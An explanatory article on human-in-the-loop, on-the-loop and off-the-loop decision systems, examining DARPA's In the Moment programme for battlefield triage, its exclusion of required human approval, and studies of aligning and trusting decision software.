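# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and autonomous decision systems: why some programmes exclude human intervention

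## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "off the loop" mean?

A decision system is software that makes a choice or helps a person make one, such as which loan applicant gets credit or which patient a surgeon sees next. Its designers must decide how much of the choice to leave to a person, and three phrases usually describe their decision. In a *human-in-the-loop* system, the software proposes, and nothing happens until a person approves or chooses. In a *human-on-the-loop* system, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. In a *human-off-the-loop* system, which many writers call fully autonomous, the software decides and acts without a person approving or supervising the individual decision.

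The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again, so the result of each action feeds into the next. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, sorted control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with a human in the loop. According to *The End of the Loop* by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), these two categories were enough for many years, until machines took over more of the work and people needed a word for someone who only watches. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of North American air defence, cited speed when he told a Senate committee that the military had to move away from "human in the loop", and from systems where "the human is the loop", towards "human on the loop".

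Much of the argument over these phrases concerns weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives definitions that other writers often borrow: an in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input. These categories are not sharply separated, since the organisation also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. The US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, includes human-supervised weapons too, so the same machine can be called "autonomous" in one document and "supervised" in another.

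### Forty casualties and one medic

Suppose that an explosion at a remote outpost wounds forty people. One medic is unhurt, along with a handful of soldiers who can carry a stretcher or tie a tourniquet but have little other medical training. The medic has software that ranks the casualties. This case resembles one that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, chose for its In the Moment programme. The programme's call for proposals, the Defense Sciences Office's *In the Moment* (2022), defines a mass casualty event as one that overwhelms the medical staff, supplies or equipment immediately available. Triage means sorting and ranking the casualties, given those resources and the military situation.

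Some of the choices will be easy, but others will be *difficult decisions* in DARPA's sense, meaning that trusted experts often disagree about them, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values complicate the choice. For example, a medic with only two units of blood left might have to choose between giving both to a man who will certainly die without them and may die anyway, and giving one each to two women who would each probably live with one unit and might live with none. Two good medics could choose differently.

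Each decision follows the same steps. First, a person or machine gathers information, such as pulse, breathing and visible bleeding, from sensors or soldiers' reports. The second step is to assess how each casualty is likely to do with and without treatment, and the third is to choose who gets what and in which order. Soldiers then act on that choice, for example by taking a tourniquet to casualty 17. The last step is to review new readings to see who has improved and who is getting worse, and then the loop starts again.

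A person can be involved at several points along this path. Before the explosion, a commander or senior surgeon can set the aims, such as whether to treat the worst injured first or save the largest number. Between choice and action, the medic can approve or refuse. While the soldiers are on their way, she can watch and call them back. A week later, a review board can use the log to ask why casualty 17 came before casualty 9. The loop labels describe only the approving and the watching. A system that runs off the loop can still have people who chose its aims and others who audit its results. DiNapoli counts the neglect of people upstream among the main faults of the vocabulary.

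With a human in the loop, the software proposes that the soldiers go to casualty 17, and they stay where they are until the medic agrees. With a human on the loop, the software sends them, and the medic sees this on her screen and can cancel the order. With the human off the loop, the software sends them to one casualty after another while the medic treats patients and pays no attention to the ranking. People still do the lifting and bandaging in that last design, but the software decides where the soldiers go.

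### Why three labels are too few

Whether a person is in, on or off the loop depends on which process the loop covers. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it when something is ahead. If the process is driving the car, including switching the cruise control on and off, the driver is in the loop. If it is only managing speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. Military cases have the same ambiguity, with higher stakes. The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft that fly with a piloted fighter, whose pilot is "calling plays", in the words of a former Air Force secretary. One could describe that pilot as in the loop or on it, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

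The medic has this problem too. Suppose she reviews the complete ranking and presses "start", and the software then works down the list. She approved the list, so she was in the loop. But after ten minutes casualty 23 gets worse, and the software moves him up eleven places without anyone's approval, so the soldiers go to him instead of to someone else. Whether this is an in-the-loop system depends on whether "the decision" means the plan or each assignment under it, and a designer can choose whichever reading sounds better.

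Engineers have had a finer scale since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. They were studying remotely controlled underwater machines. They did not think a fully autonomous machine was possible in such conditions with the technology of the day, and they wanted some of the benefits of automation without one. The original table filled three pages. Most people know the short form, which appears in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and, in slightly different words, in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation agency. The version below adds back what the short form left out.

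| Level | What the computer does | With the forty casualties | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The medic ranks everyone herself | None |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | Lists all forty with their readings, in no order | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Shows three candidates for the next treatment | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | Names casualty 17 | In the loop |
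| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Sends soldiers to 17 once the medic agrees | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends them after twenty seconds unless she cancels | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends them and notifies her | On or off the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Sends them; she can look it up | Off the loop |
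| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Sends them; its own rules settle whether she hears of it | Off the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Sends them and accepts no input from her | Off the loop |

Level 7 fits neither label well. If the medic learns at once that the soldiers have set off, she can call them back, so she is in effect on the loop. If she learns that a patient is already receiving the last unit of blood, it is too late for her to intervene.

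"In the loop" covers four of the ten levels, and they are not alike. At level 3 the medic chooses freely among three casualties, but the software has already decided that the other thirty-seven will wait, and she may not be able to find out who they are. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that this is a problem for the whole scale. Whoever filters the options may hold more power than whoever picks from what is left, so a higher number does not reliably mean more autonomy. They also note that the original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took it. Sorting forty casualties involves at least forty such steps. The same software could reasonably operate at level 10 when handing out blankets and at level 4 when handing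 out blood.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens instead distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels rather than one. (Review, the last step in the medic's loop, is not a separate function in their scheme.) Their scheme can separate two triage systems that are both "in the loop" because the medic must approve the ranking. In one, she examines every casualty and types in what she finds, and the software then proposes an order. In the other, sensors do the examining. A medic who has seen all forty casualties will notice when the software ranks a man with a crushed chest thirtieth, but one who has seen only the screen may not. However, examining the casualties herself takes time, which the software was meant to save.

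Johnson and colleagues also object to the four functions, because the scheme ignores how the steps depend on one another. The two triage systems support this objection, since automating the first step changed what the medic could do at the third, although her formal role stayed the same. Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in one a loss in the other, and instead treats them as two separate dimensions on which designers should aim high. A medic who writes the ranking rule, and can change it at any moment, has a lot of control over software that does all the ranking. But it is unclear how much control that gives her over the fate of casualty 17, since she chose the rule without knowing how it would rank him.

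DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to drop the labels and ask instead what control people keep over a system, by any means and at any stage. That is probably right for a complex system with many layers of decisions. But DiNapoli accepts that loops may still be useful for describing a single, well-defined decision. In that case, the labels show whether a decision about casualty 17 can take effect before a person has agreed to it.

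The finer scale also shows how much expert advice can differ. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises its designers not to let automation go beyond level 4, which is suggesting a preferred alternative. DARPA includes uncertainty in its definition of a difficult decision, and it wants software that can work off the loop for those decisions.

### Needing a person and allowing one

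The loop labels blur an important difference between systems that cannot work without a person and those that work without one but let a person step in.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of "autonomy". *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to operate without outside help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room by itself. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other. For example, software that could triage forty casualties unaided, but starts only when the medic tells it to and stops when she says so, is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed.

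The cases differ in what happens if a second explosion knocks the medic unconscious. Software at level 5 needs a person's approval, so it proposes casualty 17 and waits, and no soldier moves. Software at level 6 allows a veto but doesn't need approval, so it counts down its twenty seconds, receives no veto and sends the soldiers. A mixed design might handle thirty-five casualties alone and leave the five hardest to the medic, a practice called *deferral*, so it would still need her for those five.

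Software can also need a person in a less obvious way, when it can run without supervision but its results are acceptable only because someone checks them. If it misplaces four casualties in forty and the medic usually catches three of those errors, the good record depends on both of them. Without her, the software keeps running, but four errors remain instead of one. Anyone who claims that a system "does not need" a person should therefore state how well it performs without one, not only that it keeps running.

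DARPA ruled out approaches that "require" a human in or on the loop to make difficult decisions. Under that wording, software that a person can stop but doesn't have to differs from software that waits for a person's answer.

### Testing a system and using it

*Evaluation time* is the period when a programme tests a system, and *operational use* is the later period when the system handles real cases. A rule against human help can apply to either period, and the two rules are largely unrelated.

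During evaluation, the forty casualties are simulated. The testers give the software the casualties' readings, record whom it treats first and compare its choices with those of trusted medics. If a medic corrects the ranking during the test, the score measures the medic and the software together. A rule that excludes her lets the testers measure the software alone, and it affects no real patients during the test. In operational use the casualties are real, so a rule that excludes her has to rest on what happens to them: whether she has time to review the ranking, whether her changes would help, and who is accountable for the deaths.

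A hospital could test triage software alone or with a medic, and then use it either way, so four combinations are possible. It could test the software alone to learn what it contributes, and still take the cautious step of having a medic approve every decision when it is in use. That test would not show how well the medic and the software perform together. Testing the software with a medic and then using it alone is the worrying combination, because the test score doesn't measure how the software performs without the medic's help.

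Someone can therefore accept a ban on human help during testing and reject one in the field without contradiction. DARPA's call for proposals imposes both bans together by excluding approaches that require a person "at program evaluation time or in operational use".

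## What does DARPA's In the Moment programme exclude, and why?

*In the Moment (ITM)*, DARPA's call for proposals of 14 March 2022, lists seven kinds of research that fall outside the programme. The sixth, which takes up one line in a document of more than sixty pages, is any approach that would "require humans-in-the-loop/humans-on-the-loop" to make difficult decisions, either "at program evaluation time or in operational use".

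DARPA also would not fund hardware, sensing techniques, studies of human decisions that do not support an algorithm, or work that yields only a new knowledge graph (a structured map of the facts in a field). It ruled out approaches that need large numbers of human interactions to match the software to a person or group, and direct attempts to build its two example applications. These exclusions define what one programme of three and a half years would fund. They do not imply that DARPA disapproves of the excluded work, or settle how the US military may use software.

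Still, the line about human intervention is better justified than the line about hardware, because it restates the programme's purpose. DARPA opens its introduction by asking for algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities" in difficult domains.

### What the wording rules out

The word "require" in the 2022 call for proposals leaves room for software that a person can stop but does not have to. DARPA announced the research teams in June 2023 in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). In that announcement, Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, said he expected the work to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones, in which people can choose to override the algorithm. Including semi-automated decisions was therefore not a change from the 2022 call.

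The meaning of "require" is less clear for a human *on* the loop, because on-the-loop software acts by itself and so, in one sense, never requires anybody. The phrase most naturally refers to software whose results are acceptable only because someone is watching, such as a triage ranking that relies on the medic to catch most of its errors, though DARPA does not say so explicitly.

The phrase "difficult decisions" rules out software that defers the hardest cases to the medic, because those are the decisions on which experts disagree. Software that needed her approval to hand out blankets would be allowed. The ban therefore applies to the cases where a cautious designer would most want a person involved.

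The "or" means that a proposal is excluded if it fails at either time. A team could not propose software that takes the test unaided but needs a surgeon's approval in the field, although that would be a sensible product, or software that needs a surgeon's help in the test but is supposed to manage alone later. The clause concerns only people who *make* the decisions, so soldiers can still read a pulse or carry a stretcher.

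### Trust without right answers

Developers usually show that a system deserves trust by testing it against known right answers. DARPA mentions ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People agree on what the photographs show, so a developer can count the software's mistakes. Triage has no agreed answers to test against, because good medics differ over choices like the one about the two units of blood. DARPA concluded that "a different basis for trust must be found" and proposed resemblance to a trusted medic. If software handles risk and conflicting values as that medic does, people may be willing to trust it in the same way.

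To measure resemblance, researchers first put difficult cases to a small pool of trusted experts, perhaps three to five people, who answer independently and need not agree. From the answers, the researchers estimate each expert's attributes, which might include how much risk she tolerates and whether she searches for the best option or takes the first that is good enough. The distribution of these attributes shows which attitudes are common in the pool and which are rare. The software then responds to the same cases. Its alignment score, notionally between 0 and 1, measures how close its attributes are to those of the pool or of one member.

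Turek took the idea from medical imaging, according to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so evaluators check whether a computer's outline falls within the range of outlines the experts drew. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because the outline is what the radiologist needs, whereas researchers infer an attribute such as risk tolerance from a medic's choices and may infer it wrongly.

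DARPA divided the work among four groups. Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology measure the human attributes, while Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms. CACI International runs the tests. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on policy, law and ethics. DARPA planned to spend 24 months on triage in small units, matching software to a group of experts, and then 18 months on mass casualties, matching it to a single person. If DARPA found the money, a third phase would spend a year applying the results to a problem chosen by a government partner.

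DARPA chose triage partly because it suited the research. Turek told the medical magazine Proto (2022) that the programme picked triage "because it's challenging" and because it forces researchers to deal with decisions on which people disagree. The choice of triage therefore does not by itself show that DARPA had judged battlefield medics inadequate.

### Why DARPA did not want fixed priorities

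Designers can also remove the person from decisions by fixing the software's priorities in advance. DARPA looked at self-driving cars as an example of this approach and decided that it would not suit the military. A car's developers can assign risk values to different outcomes in the simulator that trains it. Those values determine the objective function, the quantity the software is trained to maximise. Developers and policymakers have to agree on the values when the software is trained, and the driver has no say.

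DARPA accepted that this may be reasonable on the road, where the rules hardly change from day to day. But a commander's intentions and the rules of engagement vary between situations and can change quickly during one. DARPA also raised an objection about trust. A driver can't independently check how the risks the car takes compare with those she would take, so she starts from her confidence in the manufacturer and adjusts with experience. If the car's choices don't match hers, insurance may soften the consequences, but a medic has no equivalent protection when software gives the blood to the wrong patient.

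The usual way to account for a person's changing intentions is to put her in the loop and ask her. DARPA instead wanted to capture her attitudes before the software was used and tune the software to them. This answers the objection about trust better than the one about change. If the commander's priorities shift ten minutes after the explosion, a profile from last month may be as out of date as the car's risk values. DARPA did ask for algorithms that balance the situation against the person's attributes and vary those attributes with context, as people do. That helps with changes covered by the tuning questions, but somebody would have to give the software new guidance for any others.

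### The two motivating examples

DARPA described two future uses. In one, soldiers with limited medical training have to sort casualties where they fell, as at the outpost once the medic is unconscious. The software would imitate a group of carefully chosen, highly experienced triage experts, whose judgement would become the standard for the whole force.

The other example is a combat support hospital, a military hospital in the field, under a senior leader such as a colonel who trained as a trauma surgeon. The software would imitate that one person. DARPA expected the leader to be responsible for the hospital's medical decisions, "including those of any autonomous system". It reasoned that she would therefore let the software work off the loop only if it matched her very closely. It envisaged a period before operational use in which she would work with the algorithm to improve the match.

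These examples need different justifications. No one in the small unit could judge the ranking, so asking a soldier to approve it would add little. But in the hospital, the colonel is the best-qualified judge in the building, so the reason for leaving her out of the loop must be that she is too busy or that decisions come too fast. Unusually, she also answers for decisions she never sees, because of an earlier decision to delegate. Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to Proto, asked whether users of such a tool would have to follow its decisions even when they disagreed. The colonel, being off the loop, would not learn of a decision in time to disagree with it.

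DARPA's examples illustrate long-term needs, and the list that excludes a human in the loop also excludes building either system directly during the programme. The operational half of the ban therefore restricts the kind of method that teams could propose. The method had to be one that could one day work without a person, although it would not be used on real patients during the programme.

### Reasons for the exclusion

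DARPA does not explain the line about loops. The reasons below are inferences from the rest of the call for proposals and from later statements by the agency and its programme manager. They support the ban better during testing than in the field.

DARPA excludes human intervention during testing because of what it set out to learn. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, written in 2025 for bidders on a related project, states the hypothesis that people will be more willing to trust software with difficult decisions if it can be matched to them individually. Delegation is taken as the sign of trust. If a medic handed over the ranking of forty casualties knowing that she could correct it, the researchers could not tell whether she did so because the software decides as she would or because she could undo its mistakes.

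The definition of trust in the call for proposals supports the same conclusion. It comes from a 1995 paper on trust in organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". In their model, a person judges how trustworthy the other seems, and her general readiness to trust affects that judgement. If her trust outweighs the risk she perceives, she takes the risk, and the outcome affects how trustworthy the other seems next time. DARPA narrowed the definition to a willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and used the alignment score as a stand-in for perceived risk. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) again presents the score as a way to establish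 appropriate trust.

A medic who approves every assignment is hardly vulnerable to the software, so her willingness to use it is little evidence of trust in this sense. However, "irrespective" means only that trust does not depend on being able to monitor, not that monitoring is ruled out. A surgeon can trust a deputy and still read the deputy's notes. The definition explains why DARPA wanted to study delegation without supervision, but it does not show that supervision is a bad idea when treating real patients.

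For operational use, the evidence is DARPA's description of the conditions. It wrote that military missions involve many rapid decisions in difficult circumstances, and that algorithms could "lighten this load on operators". If software waits for approval at every step, operators keep part of that load. This is a reason to require fewer approvals, but not to eliminate them. A medic who has no time to check forty decisions may have time to check five, yet the clause excludes software that needs her even for those five.

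The soldiers' lack of training is a stronger reason. Approval is useful only if the person giving it can tell a good ranking from a bad one, and DARPA's first example assumes that no such person is there. DARPA told bidders in 2025 that novices often face highly complex battlefield decisions when no leader or technical expert is available. A surgeon elsewhere could approve the ranking by radio, but only if the connection works. Turek discussed connectivity for military AI in general in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He pointed out that companies tend to assume some connection to the internet, which military devices in the field may not have. He added that adversaries may put pressure on the military's choice of where to use AI, so it cannot always pick convenient cases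 as a business can.

DARPA's definition of a difficult decision includes time pressure but does not specify how much. It covers both a choice that a medic must make in ten seconds and one that she has ten minutes to make. She would have time to review the software's proposal only in the second case, so time pressure supports excluding human intervention from only some of these decisions.

The absence of right answers may also help explain the exclusion, though DARPA does not connect the two. When experts disagree, a supervisor who changes the ranking may only replace one defensible choice with another, and the casualties gain nothing on average from the delay. But even difficult cases have some plainly bad options. For example, any medic, whatever her attitude to risk, would want to intervene if the software sent soldiers to a man who had already died.

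DARPA may also have excluded software that advises a human decision-maker because it was not new. Such software was already familiar in 2022, and the call for proposals rules out research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of the art".

### What people still do

People still have considerable influence despite the exclusion, mostly before casualties arrive. The software is modelled on trusted experts and can be tuned to an individual commander. To keep the tuning short, DARPA asked for methods that need no more than hundreds of questions across all the scenarios in a domain. It hoped that service members in the field could some day do the tuning themselves, as the last step before accepting a system for use.

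Kitware, one of the two companies building the algorithms, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* how such tuning can steer a decision. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute. A simple calculation then picks the option whose rating is closest to the target. Suppose the attribute is tolerance of risk and a surgeon's answers place her at 0.3. If the model rates giving both units of blood to the man at 0.8 and dividing them between the women at 0.2, the software divides them, since 0.2 is closer to 0.3. For a surgeon at 0.7, it would give both units to the man. Each surgeon has influenced the decision without seeing it, provided that the ratings are right and her answers reflect what she would do in practice.

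People also take part in the test. Triage professionals read the answers without knowing whether a person or an algorithm gave them, then choose whom they would delegate to. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, ran a trial in which participants likewise learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI. These people judge the decisions but do not correct them, so their role is consistent with the clause.

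Finally, people decide whether anyone should use the software. DARPA asked its policy team for a draft certification model, which would set out who would benefit from algorithmic triage, when it is appropriate to adopt it and how to assess that. DARPA also wanted the team to guide the developers on legal, moral and ethical questions throughout.

### The programme since 2022

Work began in 2023, several months later than planned. By October 2024 Patrick Shafto had taken over as programme manager, and the programme still aimed for autonomous decisions. *When should machines decide?* (2024), DARPA's page for a podcast episode, describes algorithms that people trust "to independently make decisions" in difficult domains.

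The second phase started in April 2025, according to Kitware, and took the company's work from triage into cybersecurity. Decisions there involve trade-offs between keeping data secret, keeping it correct and keeping it available. For example, cutting a server off from the network may stop a thief from copying patient records, but it also stops the hospital from reading them. Only some of the reasons for leaving people out apply here, because an attack can move quickly but network defenders, unlike the soldiers at the outpost, are usually trained for the job. In the CSIS interview, a year before the second phase, Turek said that cyber tools might be automated without making independent decisions, because things can go wrong even in defence.

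Kitware gives two different accounts of the work's purpose. One is that the second phase aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation", but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the software as supporting human judgement and enhancing expertise, rather than overriding or replacing them. The company is promoting tools it hopes hospitals and businesses will adopt, and many of those customers will want a person in charge. As the funder, DARPA is a better source on the programme's purpose.

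DARPA writes in its current summary that the programme investigates whether aligning "super intelligence (SI)" with individual people affects their willingness to delegate. The term here means artificial intelligence in general, not machines cleverer than any human. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and gave the new term the old one's legal definition (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A copy of the summary on Granted AI, a website that lists research grants, still has "artificial intelligence (AI)" in the same sentence.

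The summary uses the new name and sets out four goals: to characterise how people decide when the stakes are high, to test them under realistic pressure in virtual reality, to build algorithms that can match them, and to develop a theory that predicts decisions and delegation in other fields. It no longer uses the loop terms, and it emphasises what makes people willing to hand over a decision.

In August 2025 DARPA published *SBIR*, a solicitation under the Small Business Innovation Research scheme, to support In the Moment with more research on human decision-makers. The solicitation still refers to algorithms as "human off the loop" and describes their expansion in fields where decision-makers disagree. It asks small companies to find out which personal attributes predict a person's choices, and which predict willingness to delegate to another person or to an algorithm. DARPA hopes the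 results will help create systems that work "with, for, or in place of human decision-makers".

That phrase is broader than the 2022 exclusion, since a system that works with a person might well need a human in the loop. The solicitation also gives some of the reasoning missing from the original clause. DARPA writes that events in military triage often overwhelm decision-makers, and that they have no basis for deciding whether to delegate to the available technology. When a bidder asked whether any assumptions were off limits, DARPA answered that none were. A company could presumably have assumed a human in the loop, though it would have had little reason to in a project about measuring people.

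## Do people trust a system that decides difficult cases alone?

In the Moment depends on the hypothesis that people will hand difficult decisions to software that decides as they would. To test this hypothesis, researchers have to measure how closely software resembles a particular person and then find out whether that person prefers it to software that resembles them less.

### From one probe to an alignment score

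Every experiment starts with *probes*, questions that describe a situation and ask what to do. For most probes, people must pick one of a few options. DARPA wanted probes to put people under some of the strain of a real emergency, for instance by limiting their time or information, so that their answers would resemble their decisions in the field.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of triage scenarios. In one, a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse, and a medic must decide whom to treat first. The researchers labelled the answers beforehand, with treating the other person first counted as high on "moral desert", a tendency to favour patients who deserve it more, and treating the thief first counted as low. A single answer is weak evidence of this tendency, since a medic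 might pass over the thief because she thinks he will die anyway. But her answers to many different scenarios will show any consistent leaning.

The programme's evaluation team later settled on four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in the undated presentation *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The examples from the outpost are invented.

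| Attribute | A medic who is high on it | At the outpost |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened | Treats a wounded soldier before the man who planted the bomb |
| Affiliation focus | Ranks patients by how close they are to her own unit | Treats a comrade before an equally injured stranger |
| Personal safety | Puts her own safety first when there is danger | Waits for the shooting to stop before she goes to casualty 9 |
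| Search or stay | Looks for more patients instead of treating the ones she has | Leaves casualty 17 to search the rubble |

All four are attitudes rather than skills. A medic could have any combination of them and be equally good at stopping a haemorrhage.

To turn answers into a score, DARPA pictured the attributes as the axes of a map and called the spread of the trusted experts across it the *reference distribution*. Software scores well if its answers fall where many experts are. Scoring is awkward if half the experts would treat the bomber first and half would treat him last, because no expert holds the average position. The first phase avoided this problem by requiring the algorithm teams to match the largest cluster of experts.

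Soar Technology, one of the two companies that measure the attributes, gives the fullest account of the scoring. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) studied two other attributes, how much weight a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible and how much she gives to survivors' quality of life. They describe each person by a distribution rather than a single number, because someone who usually tries to save the most lives will not do so every time. When they used single numbers as targets, the scores clustered between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for software designed to match perfectly.

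They compare two distributions with a measure known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the medic's distribution, Q is the software's and M is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Suppose that a medic takes the option that saves more lives in 80% of probes. Software that takes it in 60% has a divergence from her of about 0.03, and software that takes it in 10% has a divergence of about 0.40. If the alignment score is one minus the divergence, they score 0.97 and 0.60. The second figure sounds respectable for software that usually does the opposite of what she would do, so an alignment score is hard to interpret except by comparison with other scores.

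### Steering a language model towards an attribute

Developers can only match software to a medic if they can adjust its attitudes. The simplest way to adjust a language model is to change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each question. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes Kitware's tool for changing system prompts and comparing the results.

The baseline prompt tells the model to answer multiple-choice questions about triage from established medical knowledge. The prompt for high moral desert adds that the model should favour patients with moral merit, such as people hurt while helping others, and may withhold resources from people hurt while doing wrong. The prompt for low moral desert tells it to decide by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct. The model is not retrained, but it must write out its reasoning before it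 chooses, and its settings make it answer the same question the same way each time.

Given the same case, a small model called Mistral-7B chose to treat the thief first under the baseline prompt because of the severity of the injuries. Under the high prompt, it chose the person who had tried to stop the thief, citing that person's "moral merit".

Ravichandran and colleagues repeated this with four freely available models from 2024 and six attributes. They counted how often a model chose the option labelled for its target. Without steering, the models scored almost exactly 50%. They probably weren't guessing, since an unsteered model gives the same answer whether the target is high or low and so matches one of the two. With steering, three of the models reached about 75% and the fourth 66%. The gains were uneven. Mistral-7B matched its target in 87.5% of cases that tested whether it would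 stay with a current patient, but only 56% of those that tested risk aversion.

These percentages measure how well a model follows an instruction, not how well it treats patients. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link their results to clinical usefulness and steered only one attribute at a time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found frequent labelling errors in the original 62 scenarios when they tested their own method, *DecisionFlow*, on them, so they revised the set and expanded it to 200. Models matched high targets for an attribute much more often than low ones. GPT-4, answering without any reasoning steps, matched 85.5% of high targets and 14.5% of low ones. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model ignored the target. *DecisionFlow*, which makes a model list the relevant facts and weigh each one against the target before it chooses, raised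 GPT-4's result on low targets to 55% but lowered its result on high targets to 78%.

This lopsidedness could matter a great deal to a medic, because software that leans towards the high end whatever she asks for will resemble some medics by default and others hardly at all. Kitware's later method may reduce this problem because it uses numerical targets and can aim at points between high and low. McVay and colleagues report that aligned software matched its targets significantly better than baseline software on all four of their attributes. It also did so when they set all four targets at once, using values from real participants.

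### The blinded choice

In DARPA's blinded delegation test, triage professionals compare answers to the same probes from aligned software, a baseline and an experienced human, who serves as a control. The baseline could be the same software with its knowledge of the attributes switched off, so that a preference between the two versions reflects attitudes rather than medical knowledge. The blinding keeps the professionals' general opinion of machines from influencing their choice.

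DARPA's target for the first phase was for professionals to prefer the aligned software to the baseline 60% of the time. For the second phase, DARPA gives 85% in a table and 80% in the text below it. Kitware uses 85%.

A medic meets the 85% target if, when comparing two pieces of software, she picks the aligned one 85% of the time. In January 2026 Kitware described the goal as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60% to 85%, which is easy to misread as medics handing over 85% of their decisions.

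DARPA also set a target for the alignment score, which is supposed to predict how much people trust a decision-maker. Participants would rate their trust on a survey scale, and the *intraclass correlation* between their ratings and the alignment scores should reach 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second.

### What the experiments found

In an early dry run with 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict trust for either of their attributes. One likely reason is that they used only about twelve probes per attribute, while they estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 per person in each scenario.

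For the next study, they cut each scenario to six probes and showed participants a summary of how badly each casualty was hurt, to make the trade-offs clearer. This time alignment predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for the attribute about saving lives, but not for quality of life. They then rescored the same data with a method calibrated on a larger group of people, and found an effect for both attributes. Changing the scoring after a disappointing result gives researchers a second chance to find an effect, so a new experiment would be more convincing, although the new method may well be better. Kitware reports that its aligned software earned higher trust ratings than the baseline in the first phase, but gives no percentage to compare with the 60% target.

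McVay's team has much stronger results. It recruited 75 service members, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and reports results for 64. Each participant first answered probes about the attributes. The team then picked the available software targets closest to and furthest from that participant, and showed the participant decisions made by aligned, misaligned and baseline software. When forced to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, participants delegated to the aligned software 85% of the time.

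That result equals the higher of DARPA's two targets for the second phase and is far above the 50% expected from people with no preference. However, a forced choice doesn't let a medic reject both systems and decide for herself. The presentation also reports no comparison with a human decision-maker, although DARPA's original design included one.

Participants also rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 when the software matched one attribute and .23 when it matched several. Both were statistically significant, but if these are ordinary correlations, squaring them shows that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

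A weak correlation is compatible with a lopsided choice, because a medic may trust two systems almost equally and still pick the slightly better match nearly every time she has to choose. The 85% therefore shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one.

The correlations cannot be checked against DARPA's targets of 0.3 and 0.5, because ordinary and intraclass correlations are different statistics. An ordinary correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, while an intraclass correlation generally also depends on how closely their values match. If every alignment score were half the corresponding trust rating, the ordinary correlation would be 1, but the intraclass correlation would be lower.

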